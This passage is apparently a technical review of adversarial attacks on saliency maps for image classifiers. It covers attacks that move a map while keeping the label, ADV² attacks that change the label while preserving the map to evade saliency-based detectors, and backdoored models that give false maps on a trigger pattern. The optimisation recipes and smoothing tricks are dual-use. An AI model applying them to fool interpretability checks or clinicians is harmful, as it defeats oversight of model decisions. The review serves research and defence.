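# Adversarial attacks that separate saliency maps from model predictions, in ordinary and clinical images

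## Saliency maps, predictions and the two ways they can come apart

A saliency map scores each pixel or region of an image by its importance to a model's prediction. Software usually draws the scores as a heat map. If a model labels a photograph "dog", a typical map is bright over the dog's head and dark over the lawn behind it. Researchers devised these maps because the neural networks that classify images contain millions of learned numbers, called weights, and nobody can tell why a network made a decision by reading the weights directly. Developers use the maps to find faults in models. In medicine, the hope is that doctors can check a model's diagnosis against the region the map marks.

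That check is useful only if the map and the prediction change together, and since 2017 several groups have shown how to change one without the other. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) altered photographs so slightly that a viewer would not notice, and the maps moved to different parts of the picture while the labels stayed the same. In *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018) altered images so that they received wrong labels but kept nearly the same maps. This report calls the first kind of attack a *map-changing attack* and the second a *map-preserving attack*.

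The *predictor* is the trained model that assigns a class or a probability to an image. The *saliency generator* is the procedure, or sometimes the separate network, that produces the map for the predictor's output. Papers also call the saliency generator an interpreter, explanation method or attribution method.

### What a classifier computes

An image enters the predictor as a list *x* of *d* numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 of them. For every class *c* the predictor computes a raw score *S_c(x)*, the *logit*, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

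$$P_c(x) = \frac{\exp S_c(x)}{\sum_k \exp S_k(x)}$$

The label is the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

"The prediction" can mean a logit, a probability or a label, and an attack that holds one of these fixed may let the others change. For example, the label can stay the same while its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.55. Ghorbani and colleagues require only that the label stay the same, whereas Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, apply a stricter condition and try to keep the network's whole output vector roughly constant.

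### How saliency generators work

The oldest method in common use takes the gradient of the class score with respect to the image:

$$M_i(x) = \left| \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x_i} \right|$$

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to deep image classifiers. Their motivation was a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight is a natural measure of its importance. A deep network is far from linear, but close to any one image a linear function approximates it, and the coefficients of that function are the partial derivatives. For colour images they take the largest value across the channels. The computation needs a single backward pass through the predictor. (They differentiate the logit; Zhang and colleagues differentiate the probability, so two papers' "gradient maps" may not be quite the same array.)

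A gradient measures how fast the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, which can differ greatly from the share of the score that the pixel contributed. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the one-variable example *f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)*, where ReLU, the standard building block of these networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. The function rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that, so the gradient at *x* = 2 is zero even though *x*, the only input, produced the whole increase.

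Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, starts from a baseline image *x′*, usually all black, and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual image:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

Here *F* is the output being explained. In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. The integral is therefore 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points.

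Integrated gradients also satisfy *completeness*, meaning that the scores of all the pixels add up to *F(x) − F(x′)*, the difference between the model's output for the image and its output for the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that integrated gradients is the only method that satisfies certain sets of axioms. Later work found counterexamples to these uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) recounts this history and provides other sets of axioms that do characterise the method. Completeness still holds, but it does little to hinder an attacker because it fixes only the sum of the scores, not how they are distributed across the pixels.

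*Class activation mapping*, or CAM, works further inside the network. A convolutional network passes the image through successive layers of pattern detectors, and each detector *k* in the last such layer yields a coarse grid of activations *a_k(i, j)* recording where its pattern occurs. If the network then sums each grid into one number and forms the logit as a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights *w_{k,c}*, the weights can serve for the map too:

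$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_{k,c} \, a_k(i,j)$$

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, point out that the entries of this map add up exactly to the logit, apart from a constant bias term. The map is a small grid, 14 by 14 in two of their three networks and 13 by 13 in the other, and the method enlarges it to the size of the image. This is why CAM maps look like soft blobs, while gradient maps look like scattered dots. The drawback is that CAM requires particular final layers, so Zhou and colleagues removed the final layers of three well-known networks and retrained what was left, which lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points in most cases.

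Grad-CAM, from the paper *Grad-CAM* (2016), does without the surgery. It replaces the fixed weight *w_{k,c}* with the gradient of the class score with respect to grid *k*, averaged over the grid's positions:

$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k \alpha_{k,c} \, a_k(i,j), \qquad \alpha_{k,c} = \text{average over } (i,j) \text{ of } \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_k(i,j)}$$

This works for many kinds of convolutional network, and it has become a standard choice in medical imaging.

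Mask-based methods ask which parts of the image the predictor can't do without, and find out by deleting things. The method that Zhang and colleagues attack under the name MASK searches for a mask *m* with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel:

$$\min_m \; f_c(\phi(x; m)) + \lambda \, \| 1 - m \|_1$$

The operator φ keeps the pixels where *m* is 1 and blends in noise where *m* is 0. (Zhang and colleagues describe the two values the other way round, but the penalty makes sense only on this reading.) The first term is the probability of the current class, which the search tries to lower. The second term penalizes each pixel altered. The resulting map marks a small region whose loss sharply lowers that probability.

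Running such a search afresh for every image is slow. The method RTS, the fourth of Zhang and colleagues' targets, therefore trains a network to output the mask in one pass. The training objective is

$$\min_m \; \lambda_1 r_{tv}(m) + \lambda_2 r_{av}(m) - \log f_c(\phi(x; m)) + \lambda_3 f_c(\phi(x; 1-m))^{\lambda_4}$$

where *r_tv* penalises ragged masks and *r_av* penalises large ones. The last two terms reward a mask whose contents suffice for the prediction and whose complement does not.

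These methods differ in how directly they depend on the predictor. Gradients, integrated gradients, CAM and Grad-CAM are computed from the predictor's weights and activations, without training anything else. MASK also adds no second network, but its result depends on an optimiser, a noise model and the penalty weight λ. RTS is a second model with its own weights, and part of it comes from a network pretrained on a general collection of photographs. Once trained, it runs without access to the predictor, so if someone later altered the predictor, RTS would still produce the same map for the same image and class.

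Several relatives of these methods also appear in the attack literature:

- *Gradient × input* multiplies each partial derivative by the pixel's value. For a linear model this is the pixel's exact contribution.
- *SmoothGrad* averages the gradient maps of many noisy copies of the image, typically 10 to 50.
- *Guided backpropagation* computes the gradient but sets negative components to zero on the way back through the network.
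- *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP) starts with the output and hands "relevance" back layer by layer. In the variant that Dombrowski and colleagues use, each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions.
- *DeepLIFT* is a close cousin of LRP that measures each unit's activation against its activation for a reference image.
- *Pattern attribution* runs an ordinary backward pass after multiplying the weights by learned patterns.

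### The two attacks as optimisation problems

Write *m(x)* for the map that belongs to the label the predictor assigns to *x*, δ for the change to the image, and *D* for some measure of distance between maps. A map-changing attack solves

$$\max_\delta \; D(m(x), m(x+\delta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{label}(x+\delta) = \text{label}(x), \;\; \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

which is essentially the statement of the problem by Ghorbani and colleagues. The attacker may instead have a particular false map in mind, and then minimises the distance to that target. Dombrowski and colleagues took this route.

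A map-preserving attack picks a wrong class *t* and solves

$$\min_\delta \; D(m(x), m(x+\delta)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{label}(x+\delta) = t, \;\; \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Zhang and colleagues state a more general problem, in which the attacker chooses both the wrong class and the saliency map. Their ADV² attack combines both goals in one weighted loss. The problem above is the special case in which the attacker chooses the original map.

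A saliency map is always computed for a particular class, so the same photograph has one map for "dog" and another for "cat". If a system displays the map for its current prediction, an attack that changes the prediction from dog to cat also changes which map is displayed. To keep the displayed map looking the same, the attacker has to make the *cat* map of the altered image resemble the *dog* map of the original. Ordinary adversarial examples, which are images altered only to force a wrong label, usually do not do this. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) describes how such a perturbation suppresses the map for the true class and strengthens the map for the target class, which leaves a visible discrepancy. Some proposed detectors of adversarial images rely on this discrepancy, so an attacker has a reason to remove it.

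In *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021) sort attacks by whether they change the predicted class, the explanation or both. They also consider the person who looks at the result, because which attack is useful depends on what that person can judge unaided. Anyone can see that a model has mislabelled a dog as a fire engine, but a doctor reading a difficult scan may not be able to tell that a prediction is wrong. One attack they describe changes the model's output to agree with a diagnosis that the doctor has already got wrong.

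The number ε is the *perturbation budget*. The subscript in ‖δ‖∞ means that the limit applies to the largest change in any single pixel, so every pixel may change by up to ε at once. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, a budget of 8 is about 3% of the range. Some papers, such as *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2022), instead limit the Euclidean length of the whole change. The two types of budget can't be compared directly. For example, on a scale from 0 to 1, changing 10,000 pixels by 0.01 each gives a Euclidean length of 1, and so does changing a single pixel from black to white.

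An attacker's knowledge matters as much as the budget. A *white-box* attacker has the architecture and weights of both the predictor and the saliency generator and can differentiate through them, while a *black-box* attacker sees only outputs. Zhang and colleagues assume white-box access, partly on the argument that an attacker with less access could train an imitation of the predictor, derive a saliency generator from it, and attack those instead. Whether such attacks would carry over to the original models is a matter of conjecture, which they leave for later work.

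All of this assumes that only the image has been altered. A separate line of work tampers with the model. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, retrained image classifiers with a penalty on the maps until the maps highlighted, for instance, the frame of every picture. Top-guess accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, fell by only about 2%. Fang and Choromanska (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System*, planted a trigger during training. Their chest radiograph model gave proper maps for clean images and false ones for images with a Moiré pattern, the wavy interference that appears in photographs of screens. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) gives a theoretical argument that retraining can change explanations arbitrarily. In these cases the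 attacker is whoever supplies the model, and the remedy is to check where models come from. Because the attacker has trained the model to separate its maps from its predictions, these cases reveal little about whether the two agree in a model that hasn't been tampered with.

### How attackers search, and how experimenters compare maps

The standard search procedure is *projected gradient descent*. The attacker writes the goal as a loss ℓ, a number that gets smaller as the attack gets closer to success, and repeats one update:

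$$x^{(n+1)} = \Pi\left( x^{(n)} - \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \ell(x^{(n)})\right) \right)$$

Each round computes how the loss ℓ depends on every pixel, then moves each pixel by a small fixed step α in the direction that lowers the loss. The projection Π then brings any pixel that is more than ε from its original value back within that limit. An attacker who wants only a wrong label uses a loss that depends only on the prediction. To attack the saliency map as well, the attacker adds a term for the map to ℓ and follows the same procedure.

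A gradient map is a first derivative of the predictor, so its slope is a second derivative. In a ReLU network, that second derivative is zero almost everywhere, so a gradient-based search gets no signal. Ghorbani, Dombrowski and Zhang, each with their colleagues, solve this in much the same way, by replacing the ReLU with a smooth approximation when they compute gradients. Dombrowski and colleagues use the softplus function, (1/β) log(1 + exp(βx)), which approaches the ReLU as β grows, and then test the finished image on the original network. This test is needed because an attack that works on the smoothed network may fail on the original.

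To report how far a map has moved, experimenters need a measure of similarity, and no single one has won out. The common ones are these:

- *SSIM*, the structural similarity index, compares two images or maps window by window on brightness, contrast and pattern. A value of 1 means identical.
- *IoU*, intersection over union, first applies a threshold so that each pixel counts as highlighted or not. It then divides the area that both maps highlight by the area that at least one of them highlights.
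- *Rank correlation* (Spearman's) compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels. It is 1 for the same order, near 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed ones.
- *Top-k intersection* is the share of the *k* highest-scoring pixels that two maps have in common.
- *L1 distance* and *mean squared error* average the pixel-by-pixel differences, so for these a low value means that the maps are alike. *Pearson correlation* compares the two lists of values directly.

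Zhang and colleagues borrow a rule from object detection and treat a map as plausible if its IoU with the original map exceeds 0.5. This is stricter than it may sound, because two highlighted regions of equal size must share two thirds of their pixels to reach 0.5. The score also depends on the threshold the experimenter chooses for defining the highlighted regions.

The measures can give conflicting results for the same pair of maps. Chen and colleagues show two altered versions of one image's map. The version with the smaller distance from the original shares 36% of its top 50 pixels with it, while the other shares 92%. Distances of this type count every pixel equally, so thousands of faint background pixels can outweigh the few dozen bright ones that a person would look at. Rank correlation has a similar weakness, because it gives the order of pixels near zero as much weight as the order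 at the top. A claim that a map "stayed the same" or "changed completely" therefore means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

### Two small examples

Both separations already occur in functions simple enough to check by hand.

Suppose a classifier computes a linear score over 10,000 pixels, *S(x) = w·x + b*, where every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and labels an image positive when the score is above zero. An image scores 0.6. The attacker lowers each pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and raises each pixel with a negative weight by 0.01. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so all 10,000 together lower it by 1.0, to −0.4, and the label flips. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.01.

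The gradient map of this predictor is its list of weights, which don't depend on the image. Ghorbani and colleagues use this fact to show that a map-changing attack on a gradient map needs some non-linearity in the predictor. The same fact makes a perfect map-preserving attack trivial, because any change to the image that changes the label leaves the map identical.

Integrated gradients do only a little better here. Completeness requires the map's total to fall by 1.0 along with the score, but the fall is spread over 10,000 pixels. With a black baseline and mid-grey pixels of value 0.5, each pixel's attribution has a size of about 0.005, and the attack shifts it by 0.0001, or 2%, which is too small to see in a heat map.

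A saliency map can also change while the prediction stays the same. For example, suppose a predictor takes two pixels and outputs the score *f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂)*. At (1.00, 0.99), the first pixel is larger, so the score is 1.00 and the gradient is (1, 0), which places all of the importance on the first pixel. Changing each pixel by 0.01 to reach (0.99, 1.00) leaves the score at 1.00 but changes the gradient to (0, 1), which places all of the importance on the second pixel. The rank correlation between the two maps is −1 and their IoU is 0.

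Real networks contain this function. A *max-pooling* layer passes on the largest value in each small patch, and Simonyan and colleagues note that the gradient flows back only to that input. The example depends on the two inputs being nearly equal. From (1.00, 0.50), a budget of 0.01 could not change which input is larger, so the gradient would stay the same. How often a photograph or a scan lies close to such a tie has to be tested by experiment.

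Integrated gradients make the same jump. From a baseline of (0, 0), they give (1.00, 0) before the move and (0, 1.00) after it, and both maps satisfy completeness exactly. But attributions from the Shapley–Shubik method, which comes from economics and which Sundararajan and colleagues also discuss, change little. This method switches the pixels on one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each one adds to the score. Computing it exactly is infeasible for a real image, since 10,000 pixels have 10,000 factorial orderings, but two pixels have only two. The result is (0.505, 0.495) before the move and (0.495, 0.505) after it.

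## Changing the map while the label stays the same: the first attacks on photographs

The two-pixel example shows only that a map can change abruptly while the score stays the same. Until 2017, it was an open question whether real photographs lie close enough to such jumps for anyone to exploit them. That year, Ghorbani and colleagues tried it on ImageNet. Theirs was the first known adversarial attack on an explanation method, according to the survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023).

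The short version of the paper, from the NIPS conference in 2017, has two attacks on saliency maps, called top-k and mass-centre. The version published at the AAAI conference in 2019 adds a targeted attack, which steers the map towards a region that the attacker picks.

### Three ways to move a map

All three attacks run the same loop to increase a quantity *D*, and differ only in how they define *D*. Ghorbani and colleagues first divide every map by its total, so that the scores add up to 1. Otherwise an attack could appear to succeed by making the whole map brighter or dimmer without changing the pixels' relative importance. *I_i(x)* denotes the normalised score of pixel *i*.

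The *top-k attack* records the set *B* of the *k* highest-scoring pixels in the original map, then drives their scores down:

$$D = -\sum_{i \in B} I_i(x)$$

Since the total is always 1, whatever importance *B* loses turns up somewhere else. The attacker has no say in where.

The *mass-centre attack* treats the map as a sheet of uneven weight and moves its balance point as far as it can:

$$C(x) = \sum_{i,j} I_{i,j}(x)\,(i, j), \qquad D = \| C(x) - C(x_{\text{original}}) \|_2$$

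If a map has all its importance at column 60 and the attack shifts a tenth of it to column 160, the centre moves by 10 pixels. The attack targets the centre because it often draws the viewer's eye. However, a map concentrated on a face in the middle of the picture and a map spread evenly around the frame have the same centre, so *D* would not distinguish them.

The *targeted attack* picks a region *A* and raises the importance inside it:

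$$D = \sum_{i \in A} I_i(x)$$

The loop is the projected gradient procedure with 300 rounds and a step of 0.5. A pixel that moves in the same direction every round reaches a budget of 8 after 16 rounds, so many pixels are near their limits for most of the search. None of the three formulas contains a term for the prediction. The program checks the labels only after the loop ends, when it discards any of the 300 images whose label has changed and keeps the remaining image with the largest *D*.

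On a ReLU network, this loop would fail without the softplus replacement. For example, the function max(*x₁*, *x₂*) equals *x₂* + ReLU(*x₁* − *x₂*), and its gradient map is (1, 0) at (1.00, 0.99) and at every nearby point with *x₁* above *x₂*. The derivative of *D* is therefore zero and gives the attacker no direction to move in, even though a tie is only 0.01 away. Replacing the ReLU with softplus at β = 100 changes the map at the same point to roughly (0.73, 0.27). This map shifts as soon as either pixel changes, so the search has a direction to follow. Once the search has moved the image past the tie, the attacker returns to the original function, where the map is now (0, 1).

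### What the attacks did to 512 photographs

For the main experiment, Ghorbani and colleagues used SqueezeNet, a compact classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and 512 images drawn at random from those it classified correctly. They attacked three saliency methods, namely plain gradients, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. For the last two, they used the average ImageNet colour as the reference instead of a black image. They ran the attacks at budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 on the 0-to-255 scale and compared the maps by top-1,000 intersection, rank correlation and how far the centre had moved.

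They also ran a control without an attack, randomly raising or lowering each pixel by the full budget. At a budget of 8, this noise replaced most of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels, leaving an average overlap of less than 30% for all three saliency generators. The maps still had plenty in common, since two unrelated rankings of a 224-by-224 image would share about 2% of their top 1,000 pixels.

That is the only saliency-map value the paper states in its text; it plots the rest of its results as curves. The value shows how easily the top-1,000 overlap changes. According to Ghorbani and colleagues, random noise disturbs small pockets of the map but leaves its overall shape much the same, so two maps with only 30% overlap can still look alike to a person. Because random noise alone lowers the overlap, the full drop from 100% overstates an attack's effect.

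Ghorbani and colleagues describe the top-k and mass-centre attacks as far more effective than random changes. The two attacks were about equally strong on overlap and rank correlation. The maps changed significantly even at a budget of 2, which is less than 1% of a pixel's range.

The two attacks differ on the third measure, the shift of the map's centre. The mass-centre attack moves the centre further, as expected, because it optimises for that shift. Ghorbani and colleagues found that this measure matched their impression of how different two maps looked better than the other two measures did. Integrated gradients was the most robust method on every measure, against both noise and attacks.

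They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, using 750 test images and a network they trained themselves to 73% accuracy. These maps were harder to disturb. They attributed this to image size, because a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers for the attacker to adjust and an ImageNet picture has about fifty times as many. That may well be right, but the network and the task it was trained on also differed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

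The paper's example images are more persuasive than its averages. In one, a mass-centre attack with a budget of 8 moves the importance off a monarch butterfly without changing the predicted label. *Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) uses this image to argue against the belief that saliency maps are robust, noting that the altered map attributes the label to green leaves in the background. In another example from Ghorbani and colleagues, the targeted attack moves the focus from a trailer truck to a cloud above it for every saliency method tried. They give no average for the targeted attack because someone has to choose a sensible target region in each image, so the evidence for it consists of selected examples.

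The same paper also attacks *influence functions*, which explain a prediction by identifying the training images that affected it most. It tests the attack on 200 images, using a classifier that tells roses from sunflowers. A single step designed to reduce the influence of the top three training images is enough. At a budget of 8, on average only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five. Random noise did much less damage this time, with the rank correlation still at 0.8 even at a budget of about 10. Together with the saliency results, this suggests that an explanation can withstand random noise and still be vulnerable to an attacker.

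### Dictating the whole map

Dombrowski and colleagues describe the 2017 attacks as untargeted: they produce some change in the map, with no particular structure. (This fits the early version of the paper. The truck and the cloud came later.) Their own attack asks for far more. The attacker supplies a complete false map *h^t*, with a value for every pixel, and looks for an altered image *x′* that minimises

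$$\mathcal{L} = \| h(x') - h^t \|^2 + \gamma \, \| g(x') - g(x) \|^2$$

where *h* is the saliency generator and *g* is the network's output for all classes. The first term pulls the map towards the false one. The second pulls the output back to what it was for the original image, and γ sets how much weight it gets.

The attack runs ordinary gradient descent on the pixels, again through a softplus copy of the network. After each step, it clips the pixels to the valid range so the result is still an image. The search takes 1,500 steps for most saliency generators and 500 for integrated gradients. The map term has a weight of 10¹¹ to offset the small size of the map values. Each map sums to 1 over some 50,000 pixels, so a typical entry is about 0.00002, and squared differences between entries are around 10⁻¹⁰.

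Dombrowski and colleagues got slightly better results when they increased β from 10 to 100 during the search. The max function example may explain why. At (1.00, 0.50), far from the tie, the softplus version with β = 100 is as flat as the ReLU, but with β = 10 it still has a slight slope. Starting with a small β therefore lets the search respond to distant kinks, and increasing it later makes the softplus network match the real one more closely. For DenseNet-121, they had to start at 30 because the softplus maps no longer resembled the real ones at lower values. Using softplus did not speed up the search for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), because LRP's rules don't explicitly depend on the ReLU's second derivative.

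They tested six saliency methods: gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients, guided backpropagation, LRP and pattern attribution. They ran the attack 100 times for each method on VGG-16, a standard ImageNet classifier much larger than SqueezeNet. In each run, they picked two test images at random, computed the map of one, and altered the other until its map matched. The paper illustrates this with a photograph of a dog that ends up with the map of a cat under all six methods. In another figure, the false map is a line of text stating that someone has manipulated the explanation.

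Dombrowski and colleagues found that the altered maps closely resembled the targets and the altered photographs closely resembled the originals by all three of their measures (SSIM, Pearson correlation and mean squared error). They show these scores as box plots and put the images from every run online. AlexNet, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 gave comparable results for gradient maps. On CIFAR-10, they attacked LRP maps of a VGG-16 network that was about 92% accurate, and they show two examples.

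They conclude that an attacker can turn a map into an arbitrary target, but the experiments support a slightly narrower claim. Nearly all the targets were maps that the same saliency generator had produced for another photograph, so the network was known to be able to yield maps of that kind. The line of text is a striking exception, but a systematic test with unnatural targets would have better justified the word "arbitrary". A colour photograph has three adjustable numbers for every entry in the map, which helps the attacker, but only the experiment could show that a solution exists close to the original image.

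An attack that produces a map the attacker chose in advance is stronger evidence against saliency maps than one that only scrambles the map. Scrambling could be put down to noise, which averaging or a little caution might handle. Noise can't explain an attack that gives an image of a dog the saliency map of a cat, because noise wouldn't reliably produce a chosen map. Users therefore can't treat any feature of a map as evidence about the model unless they have grounds to trust the image.

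An attacker who wants to deceive a person also needs control over where the importance goes, because the danger is a map that marks a wrong but believable part of the same picture. Ghorbani and colleagues call their altered maps meaningless in an early caption, and a viewer who sees importance scattered over a lawn may well suspect a fault. The outline of a cat on a picture of a dog would look odd too. The truck and the cloud come closer to the wrong but believable map than most of the VGG-16 runs do, even though the attack behind them specifies only a region.

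It is hard to tell from these two papers whether producing a chosen map requires a larger change to the image than disrupting the original map does. Ghorbani and colleagues limit in advance how much any pixel can change, while Dombrowski and colleagues set no such limit and measure afterwards how similar the original and altered pictures are. The two papers also use different networks.

### When the label holds but the confidence moves

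A sceptic can accept all of these pictures and still object that the label can stay the same while its probability drops a long way. If that happened, the map may have changed for a good reason, and the attack may have exposed no flaw in it.

The attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues are open to this objection because their final check covers only the label. In the published version, Ghorbani and colleagues write that the attacks don't significantly change the confidence, but nothing in the algorithm enforces this, and the examples are mixed. The confidence for the monarch butterfly is 99.9% both before and after the attack. But in the short version of the paper, the two forms of a hay picture have confidences of 66.2% and 99.6%, and in the published figure, the confidences for the llamas range from 55.4% to 99.8%.

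Confidence sometimes rises instead, as it did for SqueezeNet in all three of its examples, according to the caption in one early version of the paper. A rise is less of a problem than a fall, because the attack clearly hasn't removed the network's basis for the label. But the prediction has still changed, and a strict reader could ask whether the new map reflects whatever made the network more confident.

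Large shifts in confidence may be a side effect that the attack doesn't depend on. Ghorbani and colleagues found that, for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the direction that changes the map fastest is generally close to perpendicular to the one that changes the score fastest. A search that ignores the prediction can therefore change the map a lot before it changes the label. In one of their influence-function examples, a picture of a rose, the ranking of the training images almost exactly reverses, with a rank correlation of −0.98, though the two confidences are 99.5% and 98.1%.

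Dombrowski and colleagues address the problem directly by including a second term in their loss that penalises any change in the output. Every image kept its label. The median distance between the old and new output vectors was on the order of 0.001 for all six saliency generators. Even if all of that change fell on the winning class, its probability would only move from, say, 0.950 to 0.949. The output changed by more than the median in half of the runs, but the paper's supplement describes the changes in confidence as small.

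When a network is already nearly certain, its logits can change considerably while its probabilities barely move. With two classes, a gap of 7 between the logits gives a probability of 99.91% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%, so the gap can change by 3 with little effect on the confidence. The monarch's constant 99.9% is therefore less reassuring than it looks. Dombrowski and colleagues address this at least in their comparison of network architectures, where they hold the logits themselves approximately constant.

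So the objection is strong against the first paper but very weak against the second. The control can't rule out that the network reaches the same output by a different route, as the function max(*x₁*, *x₂*) did. Ghorbani and colleagues interpret their own results this way, arguing that the gradient map correctly shows the network's sensitivity at both images and that the fragility is in the network.

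### What later groups found with the same attacks

*Robust Attribution Regularization* (2019) ran the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues against integrated gradients, the saliency generator that had resisted them best, without changing the models' predictions. It found the maps of normally trained models "very fragile", both visually and as measured by the overlap of the top pixels and by Kendall's correlation, which compares rankings as Spearman's does. Integrated gradients may be the hardest of the three targets to attack, but they still aren't a safe choice.

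*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) adapted the top-k attack to limit the Euclidean length of the change. The search starts from a random point at the maximum allowed distance from the image, provided the label there is unchanged, and then climbs as before. It repeats this from several starting points, which makes it less likely to get stuck in a poor spot than a search that always starts from the original photograph. The attack targeted plain gradient maps and SmoothGrad maps. One comparison excludes every image on which any of the optimisation methods failed, so it measures how much damage successful attacks do but not how often attacks succeed.

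*DANCE* (2020) uses all three attacks again, with *k* set to 5,000. It proposes saliency maps that use altered copies of the image, called decoys, and reports that these maps change less under each attack than ordinary maps do.

These three teams ran the attacks to test their own remedies or guarantees, so they had some interest in the ordinary maps doing badly. Dombrowski and colleagues also proposed a remedy, but their confirmation is more independent because they wrote a different attack, tried it on four other networks and held the output to a much tighter standard.

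## Changing the label while the map stays the same: the ADV² attack

ADV², which Zhang and colleagues released in December 2018, changes the predicted label while keeping the saliency map close to the original. Dombrowski and colleagues did the opposite, changing the map while holding the prediction fixed. ADV² undercut the common hope at the time that people could use saliency maps to detect adversarial images.

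### Why maps looked like a safeguard

An ordinary attack usually disturbs the saliency map, and a person or program could look for that disturbance. Nine months before ADV², a different team trained a second classifier to tell clean images from altered ones, using both the image and its saliency data (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2018, *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency*).

More detectors followed. *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning* (2019) uses SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. In one example, a photograph of an automobile and its altered copy look the same, but the copy's SHAP scores mix features typical of automobiles and cats. *Detection Defense Against Adversarial Attacks with Saliency Map* (2020) bases its detector on Grad-CAM. *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (Saito and Wang, 2020) reports a detection accuracy of 99.81% for attacks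 that accept any wrong label and 99.87% for attacks that aim at a particular one. The review *SoK* (2022) shows saliency maps for a bird image that an attack has caused the model to label "cat", and they differ visibly from the clean image's maps for both gradients and integrated gradients.

All of these detectors rely on the map changing along with the label. That assumption is reasonable if the attacker ignores the map, but an attacker can also take the map into account.

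### One search with two goals

ADV² adds a term for the map to the loss of an ordinary attack. Let *t* be the wrong class the attacker wants, *P_t(x′)* the probability the predictor gives it, and *m_t* the map the attacker wants to see. The attack solves

$$\min_{x'} \; -\log P_t(x') + \lambda \, \| m(x') - m_t \|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x' - x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

To preserve the map, the attacker sets *m_t* to the map of the clean image. The attacker then runs the usual projected gradient descent, with steps of 1/255 and a budget of 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. That budget is just under 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, about the same as the largest Ghorbani and colleagues used.

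The first term is logarithmic, so it falls from 6.9 when the wrong class has a probability of 0.001 to only 0.01 when the probability reaches 0.99. Once the wrong label is secure, this term can fall very little further, and later steps mostly improve the map. The weight λ sets the balance between the terms. Zhang and colleagues tuned it separately for each kind of map, with values such as 0.007 for gradient maps and 0.204 for CAM.

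They also found it inefficient to pursue both goals from the start. It worked better to run an ordinary attack for about 400 rounds and then add the map term. The first stage quickly finds an image that gets the wrong label, and the second searches nearby for one that also has the right map.

### Adapting the search to four saliency generators

The plain search works for some saliency generators and fails for others, so Zhang and colleagues adapted it to each of their four targets.

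*Gradient maps* are difficult to attack in ReLU networks because the ReLU's gradient is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so its second derivative is zero and can't guide the search. The remedy resembles the softplus replacement, but the attackers smooth the ReLU's gradient directly. For a positive input *z*, they replace the 1 with *z*/√(*z*² + 0.0001), which gives 0.98 at *z* = 0.05 and has a slope that the search can use. This worked significantly better than the plain ReLU gradient or a sigmoid curve.

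With gradient maps, the search stalls if the wrong class reaches a probability of 1, because the gradient of the prediction loss vanishes. Zhang and colleagues therefore aimed for a probability slightly below 1, drawn at random from between 0.95 and 1 early in the search and between 0.99 and 1 at the end.

*CAM* can be attacked with the ordinary search because its map is a weighted sum of activations, which respond smoothly enough to changes in the pixels. Grad-CAM is slightly harder because its weights are gradients, which barely respond to small changes in the image. The search still worked because Grad-CAM's activations do respond.

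*RTS* produces its map with a second network, so a single change to the image has to fool both networks. The second network has an encoder, which extracts features from the image, and a masking network, which turns those features into a map. Guiding the search by the final map alone often failed, because the encoder largely determines that map. Zhang and colleagues added a third term to the loss that measures the distance between the encoder's output for the altered image and its output for the target class.

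*MASK* is the most awkward target because its map is the result of a search. The attack becomes one optimisation nested inside another:

$$\min_{x'} \; \ell_{adv}(x', m^*(x')) \quad \text{where} \quad m^*(x') = \arg\min_m \, \ell_{map}(m; x')$$

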